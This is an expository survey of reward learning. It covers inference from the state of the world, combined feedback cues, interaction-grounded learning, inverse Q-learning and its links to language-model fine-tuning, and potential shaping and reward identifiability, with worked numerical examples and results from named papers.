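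But the press was very unlikely even under B, where the shortcut is worth 6 and Alice has no good reason to stop the robot. A better explanation is that the right candidate is missing from the list. If the robot had also given a 1% probability to a candidate under which the shortcut was worth −10, perhaps because lava destroys the robot, the press would have raised that probability to 89%. A posterior over A, B and C alone doesn't show that a candidate is missing, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one however badly the candidates fit.

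### The state in which people left the world

A robot can also learn what people want from what they did before it arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice tells a robot to cross a room to the purple door, but forgets to mention the vase in the middle. She has been walking around that room for some time, so it would be surprising for the vase to still be intact if she didn't care about it.

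Evidence about what someone cares about can build up over repeated actions. Suppose Alice crosses a room by one of two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't mind breaking it, the vase has a one-half chance of surviving each crossing. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3, she takes the safe route about 95% of the time (with β = 1). After one crossing, an intact vase is about twice as likely if she cares about it than if she doesn't. After five, it is about 25 times as likely. An unmarked carpet on either route is much weaker evidence, because people can walk on a carpet without changing how it looks.

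The robot did not see Alice's route, so Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of every trajectory that could have led to the current state:

P(state | r) = Σ P(trajectory | r), over all trajectories that end in that state.

Each trajectory's probability comes from a model in which Alice chooses her actions approximately rationally, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm then searches for the reward weights that make the observed state most probable, with a prior that favours small weights. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the written one, and the robot optimises the sum. (The version in Jeon and colleagues' table averages the *rewards* of the possible pasts instead of adding up their probabilities, so an absurdly roundabout past counts as much as a sensible one.)

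Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against two general-purpose ways of discouraging side effects. One penalises any change from the initial state, and the other penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

| Situation | Written reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
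| Toy train moving on a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no written reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | succeeds | only if penalty is small | only if penalty is small | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

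The penalties fail where people want something to change. In the apple world, the robot sees a basket with two apples in it beside some trees, infers that someone has been picking them, and continues picking, while the robot that penalises change does nothing. In the train world, the robot that penalises change steps on the train and breaks it to keep it in one place.

In the last row, Alice's route never went near the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started and considered every possibility. Some of the imagined routes passed the vase, so it learned to avoid the vase.

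The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it overestimates this, it becomes more certain about what to avoid, as in the five crossings, but less certain about what to do. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she can't have wanted apples very much. Shah and colleagues also note that the world contains things people value but did not bring about. The air contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so this method would not infer that people want it there.

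These experiments required known dynamics, features chosen by hand, and worlds small enough for the algorithm to enumerate every state. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the first two with learned models, which simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state, sampled from a policy that already performed it optimally. However, Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should take on tasks it has inferred from a single state, since it might do those instead of the one Alice set.

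### Combining cues

A robot can combine different kinds of cues by multiplying their likelihoods, as it does with rewards written for separate maps. Each likelihood has its own choice set, grounding and β, so the robot can treat Alice as careful when she writes rewards and clumsy when she pushes a heavy robot arm.

Jeon and colleagues combined several kinds of cue in a simulation of a robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate weightings of these goals. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but the rest still led to different behaviour in two new environments, where some brought the arm too close to the person. One improved trajectory and one comparison then narrowed the set until every remaining candidate produced the best behaviour in all four environments. The simulated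 person made no mistakes, so the study shows that the cues complement one another but not how many a real person would have to give.

The robot can also choose which kind of cue to request, using the information gain from the previous section. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later. A demonstration rules out many candidates at once, but further demonstrations soon add little, while a well-chosen comparison can still separate two similar candidates. A robot that could request both reached low regret faster than one limited to comparisons, and ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations.

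As with separate rewards, the cues have to be independent given the true reward. Suppose Alice shouts "not that way!" while pushing the robot onto the detour. If the robot counts the shout and the push as separate choices of the detour, the probability of B rises from 84% to 97%. But both came from one glance at the map, so they would share any mistake she made in it, such as taking red tiles for lava.

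### What the choice of cue reveals

Independence also fails when a person can choose between kinds of feedback. If the off switch is Alice's only control, pressing it shows that she would rather have the robot stop than cross the lava. If she could also have steered the robot onto another route but pressed the switch anyway, she must have thought that the other routes were no better than stopping.

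Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and model it with the same rule. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀ × the average reward she can expect from it), and then picks an option within that kind. The extra parameter β₀ represents how carefully she chooses between kinds.

They tested this in a simulated grid world with lava, where the person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. On one map, every available correction passed through lava, so switching off was best. A robot that accounted for the meta-choice became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the use of the off switch. On another map, a correction was best, and by not using the off switch, the person showed that she cared about the robot reaching its goal. Accounting for the meta-choice lowered regret on new maps, and the improvement grew with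 β₀.

When a simulated person picked a kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed she had chosen it carefully, the robot's beliefs went badly wrong and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption if people turn out to choose poorly. A person may also press the off switch only because it is closer than the robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues suggest accounting for effort in the model but did not test this.

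### Tests with several kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments covering walking and swimming robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each kind, then trained an agent on each reward model. They applied the Bradley–Terry model directly to comparisons, corrections and comparisons between descriptions. They also applied it to demonstrations, by assuming that a person would prefer the demonstrated trajectories to random behaviour.

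Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments. Descriptions generally did best and held up well when the researchers added noise, while demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. In some environments, though, every kind fell well short of training on the true reward. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, which probably inflated the results for descriptions in particular. For each description, the program averaged the true reward over a group of situations, so the reward model in effect received 10,000 direct measurements of the true reward. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

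A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the agent would perform. For a simulated humanoid, reward models with low correlation produced nearly expert behaviour, while for a four-legged robot, highly correlated ones produced mediocre behaviour. Testing a learned reward therefore has to include testing the behaviour it produces.

Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, in one version giving more weight to the more certain models. The combination matched the best single kind for one running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. The experiment did not test Jeon and colleagues' multiplication rule, which combines the evidence into one posterior. When finished reward models are averaged instead, a poor one can make the combined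 prediction worse.

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single combined likelihood with people. A robot arm fetched ingredients and a person assembled them into pizzas. The robot knew which pizza they were making but not how the person liked to work, such as whether cheese went on before sauce or how many ingredients could be on the table at once. Eight weights described these preferences.

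The person could press one button to approve of the robot's last action and another to object. The robot took approval to mean the action was better than the alternatives, and an objection to mean one of the alternatives would have been better. It also learned from the person's own work. If she put an ingredient back, for example, the robot treated that as a choice among everything she could have done at that moment. Her action is an *implicit* signal because she does it to make the pizza, not to teach the robot. It reveals what she wants from the robot only if the same preferences govern both partners' actions, which is the method's central assumption.

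The table shows the error in the learned weights and the share of robot actions that would have conflicted with the person's preferences. The simulated people made ten pizzas and the real people made three.

| Signals used | Error, simulated people | Error, 21 real people | Conflicting actions, 21 real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's own actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
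| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |

Combining the signals was clearly better in simulation. With real people, the differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and using the person's own actions alone led to the fewest conflicts. The simulated people pressed the correct button after every action, whereas real people sometimes forget. In the simulations, error also rose when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions. Candon and colleagues estimated β for the real participants from a practice pizza, which provided little data. They computed the preferences afterwards from recordings, so nobody has yet shown that a robot using this method becomes a better partner during the work.

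Chat systems face the same problem, because a single user reply can contain several signals. "You left out the units, and make it shorter this time" combines a complaint that applies to every future answer with a request that applies to only one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) has the language model split such replies into components. The model then decides whether each component should change its default behaviour, change it only under certain conditions, or not be learned as a behaviour. This means choosing a grounding for each component before updating on it.

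### When the meaning of the signal is unknown

All the methods so far assume that the robot knows what each option stands for, but sometimes nobody does. For example, a person may gesture at a robot in their own way, or control a prosthetic arm through electrodes whose readings drift from week to week. One remedy is to find a single signal whose meaning is clear and use it to interpret the rest. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) did this on Twitter, using a rare but explicit request such as "don't show me this" to help establish what likes, clicks and replies indicate about how much a user values a post.

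*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies how a learner can choose good actions without ever seeing a reward. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks one of K actions and receives some feedback, such as a list of electrode readings. A hidden reward of 0 or 1 records whether the action was right. The learner has to learn a policy together with a *decoder* that guesses the reward from the feedback.

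Choosing the pair with the highest decoded reward would fail immediately, because a decoder that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead compare the policy with one that acts at random:

score = average decoded reward of the policy − average decoded reward of random actions.

They assume that the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, and not on the situation or the action in any other way. The decoder then makes the same errors whichever policy is in use, and the score equals

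(V(policy) − V(random)) × Δ

where V is the true average reward and Δ is the decoder's average output when the reward is 1 minus its average output when the reward is 0. For any decoder with a positive Δ, a higher score means a better policy. The decoder that always outputs 1 has a Δ of zero and scores nothing.

The score can still be positive when the policy and the decoder are both wrong. A decoder that mistakes pleasure for annoyance has a negative Δ, and multiplying it by the negative margin of a policy that is worse than random gives a positive score. Suppose the task is to name a handwritten digit, so random guesses are right 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that is exactly reversed, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the learner can tell the two pairs apart. With only two possible answers,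 both pairs score 0.5, and the learner cannot tell from any amount of data whether the person is pleased or annoyed. Xie and colleagues therefore also assume that random actions are usually wrong.

Under these assumptions, a learner that alternates between random exploration and its best current policy provably has a total regret over T rounds that grows roughly as T^(2/3). Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly: cutting it by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The learner must first take purely random actions for a period so that it doesn't settle on the reversed solution.

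In a digit recognition test, the learner's only feedback on each guess was another image, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong. The learner was not told which digit meant a right answer. From 60,000 random guesses, it learned to name 82% of digits correctly. An otherwise similar learner that saw the true reward for each guess reached 86%, and one that saw every correct label reached 91%.

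Clustering the feedback would also have worked in this test, but Xie and colleagues prove that clustering fails in general. Suppose a right answer produces an image of a 3, and a wrong answer produces any of the other nine digits at random. If the learner guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often. The same would be true if 7 meant success, so the learner can work out which digit means success only from how the feedback relates to the situations and actions.

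The theory's weakest point is its assumption that feedback depends only on the reward. Xie and colleagues concede that brain signals carry over from one moment to the next, although neuroscientists routinely remove such effects before analysing their data. The theory also does not cover whether the hidden reward represents what the person wants overall. If Alice winces at the squeak of the robot's wheels and not at its route, the learner will correctly decode her displeasure and learn to drive quietly, because it optimises whatever causes the signal.

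Later papers relaxed the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) allows it to depend on the situation, including who the user is, so one person's shrug can mean the same as another's smile. The learner acts at random for a while and trains a model to guess, from the situation and the feedback, which action it took. If one action in ten is right, feedback that means "right" identifies the action with certainty, while feedback that means "wrong" leaves nine possibilities at about 11% each. A confident guess therefore indicates a reward of 1. The regret bound also grows as T^(2/3), but it requires that in every situation few actions are good and at least one is good enough.

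The user may also reply in words. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), the agent again never sees its reward and reads text instead. The agent has a verifier that checks whether each hypothesis about the task is consistent with the user's text, so the model assumes the agent already understands the language.

All of these involve a single action per round. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which an assistant asks questions before it answers and the user reacts only at the end. The regret bound weakens to T^(3/4), so cutting the average loss tenfold takes about ten thousand times as many rounds. Some conversations also reach a dead end where every possible reply is equally good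 or bad. The user reacts the same way there whatever the assistant does, so the assistant cannot learn from the reaction how bad the dead end is, and the designer has to supply that number.

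## Inverse Q-learning: recovering a reward from a value function

Inferring a reward from demonstrations by Bayes' rule usually requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Inverse Q-learning avoids this by learning a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward an agent can expect from a given point on. The right kind of value function determines both the demonstrator's behaviour and a reward that would explain it.

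### Q-functions and soft values

A reward function scores one step at a time, but a step that scores well may lead to low rewards later. A *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), scores action a in state s by adding the immediate reward to the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a *discount factor* γ multiplies them once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

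Inverse Q-learning uses a "soft" Q-function, which assumes that the agent values some randomness as well as reward. Its policy is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to the Q-values in each state:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The *soft value* of the state is the logarithm of the denominator:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Suppose a state offers two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11. The agent therefore picks the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27, and the soft value is log 10.11, or 2.31. The soft value is higher than the better action's Q-value of 2 because it includes a bonus for randomness. This bonus is the entropy of the choice, 0.58 in natural logarithms, which is added to the average Q-value under the policy, 1.73.

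### From values back to rewards

By definition, a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the example, suppose γ = 0.9, the first action leads to a state with a soft value of 1, and the second ends the episode. The rewards are then 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These are almost equal, so the agent prefers the first action mainly because of the value of the state it leads to.

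*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one if the dynamics are fixed and γ is below 1. The formula gives one reward for each Q-function. Conversely, one can compute Q from a reward by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the reward plus the discounted soft value that the guess implies. Each round reduces the error to at most γ times its previous size, so every starting guess converges to the same Q-function.

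The recovered reward depends on the dynamics. If the first action led to a state with a soft value of 2, the same Q-values would imply a reward of 0.2 instead of 1.1. The agent's behaviour also doesn't determine a unique reward. Adding 1 to both Q-values leaves the choice probabilities at 0.73 and 0.27, but it raises both rewards by 1 and lowers the reward of any action leading into this state by 0.9. The difference between these rewards can matter when they are used in another environment.

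### One function instead of two opponents

Older methods of inverse reinforcement learning solve two nested problems. They look for a reward that maximises

demonstrator's average reward − (best policy's average reward + its entropy) − penalty on the reward.

An inner loop has to find the best policy for each reward. Adversarial methods such as GAIL, published in 2016, train a reward-like function and a policy against each other. Garg and colleagues describe this training as unstable and sensitive to minor implementation details.

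Their algorithm, IQ-Learn, needs only a Q-function, which supplies the policy and the reward through the two formulas above. The term in brackets also simplifies, because the most that a soft policy can collect from the start, entropy included, is the soft value of the starting state s₀. The nested problem becomes:

choose Q to maximise E[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first average is over the steps the demonstrator took, and it rises when those steps have high implied rewards. The second term stops the algorithm from raising every reward. The function φ includes the penalty. In the version Garg and colleagues used for their main tests, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), so the penalty exceeds the reward when the reward is large.

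To see what the penalty does, suppose Alice drives her robot along one of two routes, dirt or grass, and takes the dirt route in three drives out of four. The episode ends after each drive, so the Q-values are the rewards, and γ can be set to 0. Without the penalty, the objective is the average log-probability of her choices. It is maximised whenever the reward for dirt is 1.10 higher than the reward for grass, such as 1.10 and 0 or 101.10 and 100. With the penalty and α = 5, the only optimum is about 0.25 for dirt and −0.75 for grass. The penalty fixes a zero point, but it also shrinks the difference slightly, so the learned policy takes the dirt route 73% of the time instead of 75%.

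Garg and colleagues prove that the new problem has the same unique solution as the nested one. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a Q-function that can take any value for each state-action pair, a strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards everywhere, like a square), and exact knowledge of how often the demonstrator takes each action. They also prove that the objective is concave, so it has no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck. This second proof requires that φ never decreases, but the squared version decreases once x exceeds 2α. An appendix shows that x does not exceed 2α at the solution, although the objective may not be concave elsewhere. A neural network trained on a few demonstrations does not meet these conditions, so the case for using IQ-Learn in practice rests on experiments.

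IQ-Learn's 2021 imitation results were the best of their time. With one demonstration per task, it reached at least 93% of the demonstrator's return on five simulated robots. On the hardest, a humanoid, it reached 98%, compared with 4% for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the demonstrator on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This was measured in the environment where the algorithm learned, and Garg and colleagues list the rewards' dependence on the environment's dynamics as a limitation.

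### Comparisons without a reward model

To learn from people's comparisons, developers normally fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to compute Q-values from it. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) leaves out the reward model. It puts the reward implied by the Q-function, Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], into the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each segment of behaviour by the sum of this reward over its steps. Training adjusts Q until the formula's probabilities fit the comparisons.

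In the earlier example, the two actions had rewards of 1.1 and 1. A person comparing them as one-step segments would prefer the first only 52% of the time, but an agent with the same reward would choose it 73% of the time. The formula assumes that people judge a segment only by the reward collected within it, while the agent also considers what happens afterwards.

Two things complicate the substitution. First, the soft value in the formula has to belong to the best policy for the implied reward, and that reward keeps changing during training. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and improving V with an ordinary reinforcement learning update. Second, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every Q-value, so the values can keep growing.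 Hejna and Sadigh prevent this with a penalty on the squared implied rewards. When they removed it, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10.

The method provably converges to the best policy for the penalised reward if the underlying learning algorithm always finds the best policy for a fixed reward and the penalised loss has a single minimum. A squared penalty guarantees a single minimum when the states and actions fit in a table.

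Hejna and Sadigh tested Inverse Preference Learning on eight datasets with human comparisons, against their own version of the usual approach, which uses a separate reward model. Inverse Preference Learning scored higher on two, came within three points on four, and did clearly worse on two (75 against 103 on one of them). Its scores varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 instead of 8.2. It used about 280,000 parameters, compared with 350,000 for the usual approach and 2.9 million for one based on a transformer. The tests support using it as a smaller substitute for a reward model, but they don't show that it is more accurate.

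When a task has only one step, the method's reward reduces to the implicit reward of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that rewards defined by a language model's own probabilities often generalise worse than those from an explicit reward model.

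### Language models as Q-functions

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In a decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The dynamics are therefore known exactly, which is rare in robotics. The model computes a number called a *logit* for each possible token and converts the logits into probabilities with the same formula as the soft policy. Researchers can therefore treat the logits as Q-values and calculate a reward for every token.

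Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IQ-Learn to models with up to three billion parameters. They rewrote its objective as a loss with two parts:

loss = average over demonstrated tokens of [−log π(a | s) + λ × (implied reward)²]

The first part is the loss used in *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Setting λ to zero leaves only this part. The second part links each token to those that follow, because the implied reward includes the soft value of the next state. Adding the second part slightly improved performance on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. With one family of models, it also produced more varied responses. It increased the computation per update by 4% to 44%, depending on model size.

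Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the recovered rewards reflected the quality of the generated responses. They added up the rewards for each response and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and a standard score for the task.

| Task | IQ-Learn, with some of the model's own responses in training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
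| Translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The low figure for mathematics may reflect the fact that accuracy depends only on the final answer and ignores most of the response.

The right-hand column is awkward for a claim that became popular in 2025, that supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that fine-tuning is the special case of IQ-Learn with γ = 1 and no penalty on the reward. A response of two tokens is enough to show why. The implied rewards are Q₁ − V₂ for the first token and Q₂ for the second, after which nothing follows. IQ-Learn maximises their sum minus the starting value V₁, which is

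(Q₁ − V₂) + Q₂ − V₁ = (Q₁ − V₁) + (Q₂ − V₂).

Each bracket on the right is the log-probability of a token, so the objective is the one that fine-tuning already maximises.

The rewards of a whole response sum to its log-probability plus V₁. V₁ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the recovered reward only ranks responses by their existing probability under the model. How the reward is split between tokens is also partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes the implied rewards but not the fine-tuning loss.

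Li, Vu and colleagues get a more useful signal by comparing two stages of training. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. Tokens that became more probable in the second half get a positive reward. In one worked answer about overtime pay, they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most of the other tokens' rewards barely changed.

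They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, many written by other language models, and then trained them further with this reward. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4o rated the resulting models' responses above those of the fine-tuned models in 57% to 67% of comparisons. Without the halfway copy, the figure was between 45% and 51%, so the plain log-probability gave no improvement. One reason is that log-probabilities are never positive, so they favour short responses.

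Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in a recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without one, so the bound does not cover the reward they take from fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the optimal policy matches the demonstrator exactly. This assumption fails in the example where Alice took the dirt route 75% of the time and the learned policy took it 73% of the time.

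*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any model trained to predict the next token. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. That assumption is hard to accept for internet text. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes the recovered reward as a measure of the data's logical consistency, but the same algebra would also work for a model trained on nonsense.

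Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, show that a model optimising its own log-probabilities comes to write repetitive, formulaic text. If one token has probability 0.6 and another 0.4, the first always earns a higher reward, so the best policy picks it every time. Their correction adds a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning on good writing made more probable, and reduces the bonus for tokens that are already nearly certain. On a benchmark of long-form writing, one model scored 83.1 after fine-tuning, 84.5 after training on plain log-probabilities and 86.3 with the correction. Another model averaged 44.1, 48.9 and 50.2 on six mathematics benchmarks. Log-probability can thus be a helpful signal despite its bias, particularly in mathematics, where confident answers are more often right.

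### Methods that train a separate reward

Other work on language models is also called inverse reinforcement learning but keeps the reward separate from the policy, as GAIL does. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's responses. Its only input is eight numbers per response, including the response's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. As the model improves, they retrain the classifier on the model's recent responses. Because there are so few features, developers can see what the reward depends on.

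They tested this method, PARED, on a model with three billion parameters, using separate demonstrations for adults and children. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. Another language model compared each trained model's responses with the original model's. The table shows how often this judge chose the trained model's response, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
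|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | not reported |

The most informative comparison is with the last row, which uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores as PARED. Simply training the fine-tuned model to raise those scores made it worse. PARED did better by learning what scores good responses tend to have. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

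The classifier was much better at recognising demonstrations than at choosing among a model's responses. Given one demonstration and one response from a model, it scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When it picked the best of 16 responses from that model, the judge preferred its pick to a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much.

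Researchers have built similar designs for reasoning tasks. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's, and both the critic and the model reason before they respond. The model can therefore learn from worked answers when no program can check correctness. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also infer a reward for the steps of an expert's reasoning. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use a language model as a tool rather than as the learner. It writes candidate reward functions as code, which people can read and check, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best explain expert behaviour in simulated robots and phone apps.

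### The demonstrator as the standard

In IQ-Learn, the recovered reward has a direct link to imitation. With the squared penalty, the solution gives each action a reward of

2α × (1 − learner's frequency / demonstrator's frequency).

For Alice's dirt route this is 10 × (1 − 0.731 / 0.75), or about 0.25. The reward is positive for actions the learner takes less often than Alice does and negative for those it takes more often. If Alice drove over the grass one time in four by mistake, the learned policy reproduces the mistake, crossing the grass 27% of the time. A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value would avoid the grass, but it would still copy any mistake she makes consistently.

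IQ-Learn also returns a single reward estimate, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Because it averages over demonstrations, three dirt drives out of four and 300 out of 400 give the same rewards. A Bayesian method would take the number of drives into account. Suppose that either dirt is worth 1.10 more to Alice than grass, or she is indifferent. Three dirt drives out of four favour the first possibility by less than two to one, whereas 300 out of 400 favour it by more than 10²² to one. After only four drives, a robot that kept both possibilities open would have good reason to ask her.

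In offline tests, Garg and colleagues found that IQ-Learn earned higher returns than AVRIL, which, unlike IQ-Learn, keeps an approximate posterior over rewards. The tests measured performance on the demonstrated task, where a robot gains little from knowing what else the demonstrator might have meant. On a map with lava, a network trained on Alice's drives over dirt and grass would still produce a Q-value for driving into the lava, with no indication that the value was a guess.

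## Carrying an inferred objective to new environments and tasks

A reward should be more useful than a record of behaviour when the world changes. If Alice's robot gets new wheels or moves to another garden, the way she drove it before may no longer be right to copy, but she still dislikes grass. But an inferred reward can fit everything she did in one environment and still lead to the wrong action in another, even if the new environment contains nothing unfamiliar.

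### Potential shaping

The main cause is a family of changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described this family, now called *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the trajectory gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the total. If all trajectories start in the same state and end in the same state, their totals change by the same amount, so the best one is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe for every environment.

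Designers often use shaping to speed up learning. For example, they may reward a robot for each step towards its target and penalize it equally for each step away.

In the following example, the agent chooses between two actions, one leading to state x and the other to state y, and the episode ends one step later. There is no discounting, and the potential is 3 in state y and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
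|---|---|---|
| Action 1, which leads to x | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2, which leads to y | 0 | 3 |
| Final step from x | 0 | 0 |
| Final step from y | 0 | −3 |

Under both rewards, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0, so action 1 is best. If action 1 instead leads to y and action 2 leads to x, the true totals are still 1 and 0, but under the shaped reward action 1 earns 1 − 3 = −2 and action 2 earns 3 + 0 = 3. An agent that optimises the shaped reward therefore picks action 2 and earns 0 true reward instead of 1.

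Watching a demonstrator in the original environment cannot reveal the problem, because a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 takes action 1 in 73% of choices under either reward. After the swap, the true reward still predicts 73%, but the shaped reward predicts less than 1%.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) attributes this failure to rewards that depend only on the state and action. The bonus of 3 is for arriving in y, but the shaped reward attaches it to action 2. A reward that also depended on the destination could still be correct after the swap, since action 1 would earn 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. But action 1 never leads to y in the original environment, so the demonstrations give no evidence about the reward for that transition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)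 proves a general version of this. If a model of behaviour predicts the same behaviour however a reward is spread over the possible next states, a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to give the optimal policy under any other. The same problem arises when the discount factor changes if potential shaping does not affect the model's predictions.

### What one environment leaves open

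Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of a reward function a single environment leaves undetermined. They assume that the demonstrator follows a soft policy, as in inverse Q-learning, and that the observer knows the exact probability of every action. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a six-by-six grid with four moves, for instance, the reward function has 144 numbers and the policy supplies 108, which leaves 36 free.

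These free numbers are the soft values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of values is consistent with the observed policy, and that each choice gives exactly one reward, by the formula from inverse Q-learning. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on an action's immediate reward combined with what the action leads to later, and the two cannot be separated using one environment. The ambiguity is even greater if the demonstrator always takes the best action instead of following a soft policy, because then even a reward that is the same for everything is consistent with the demonstrations.

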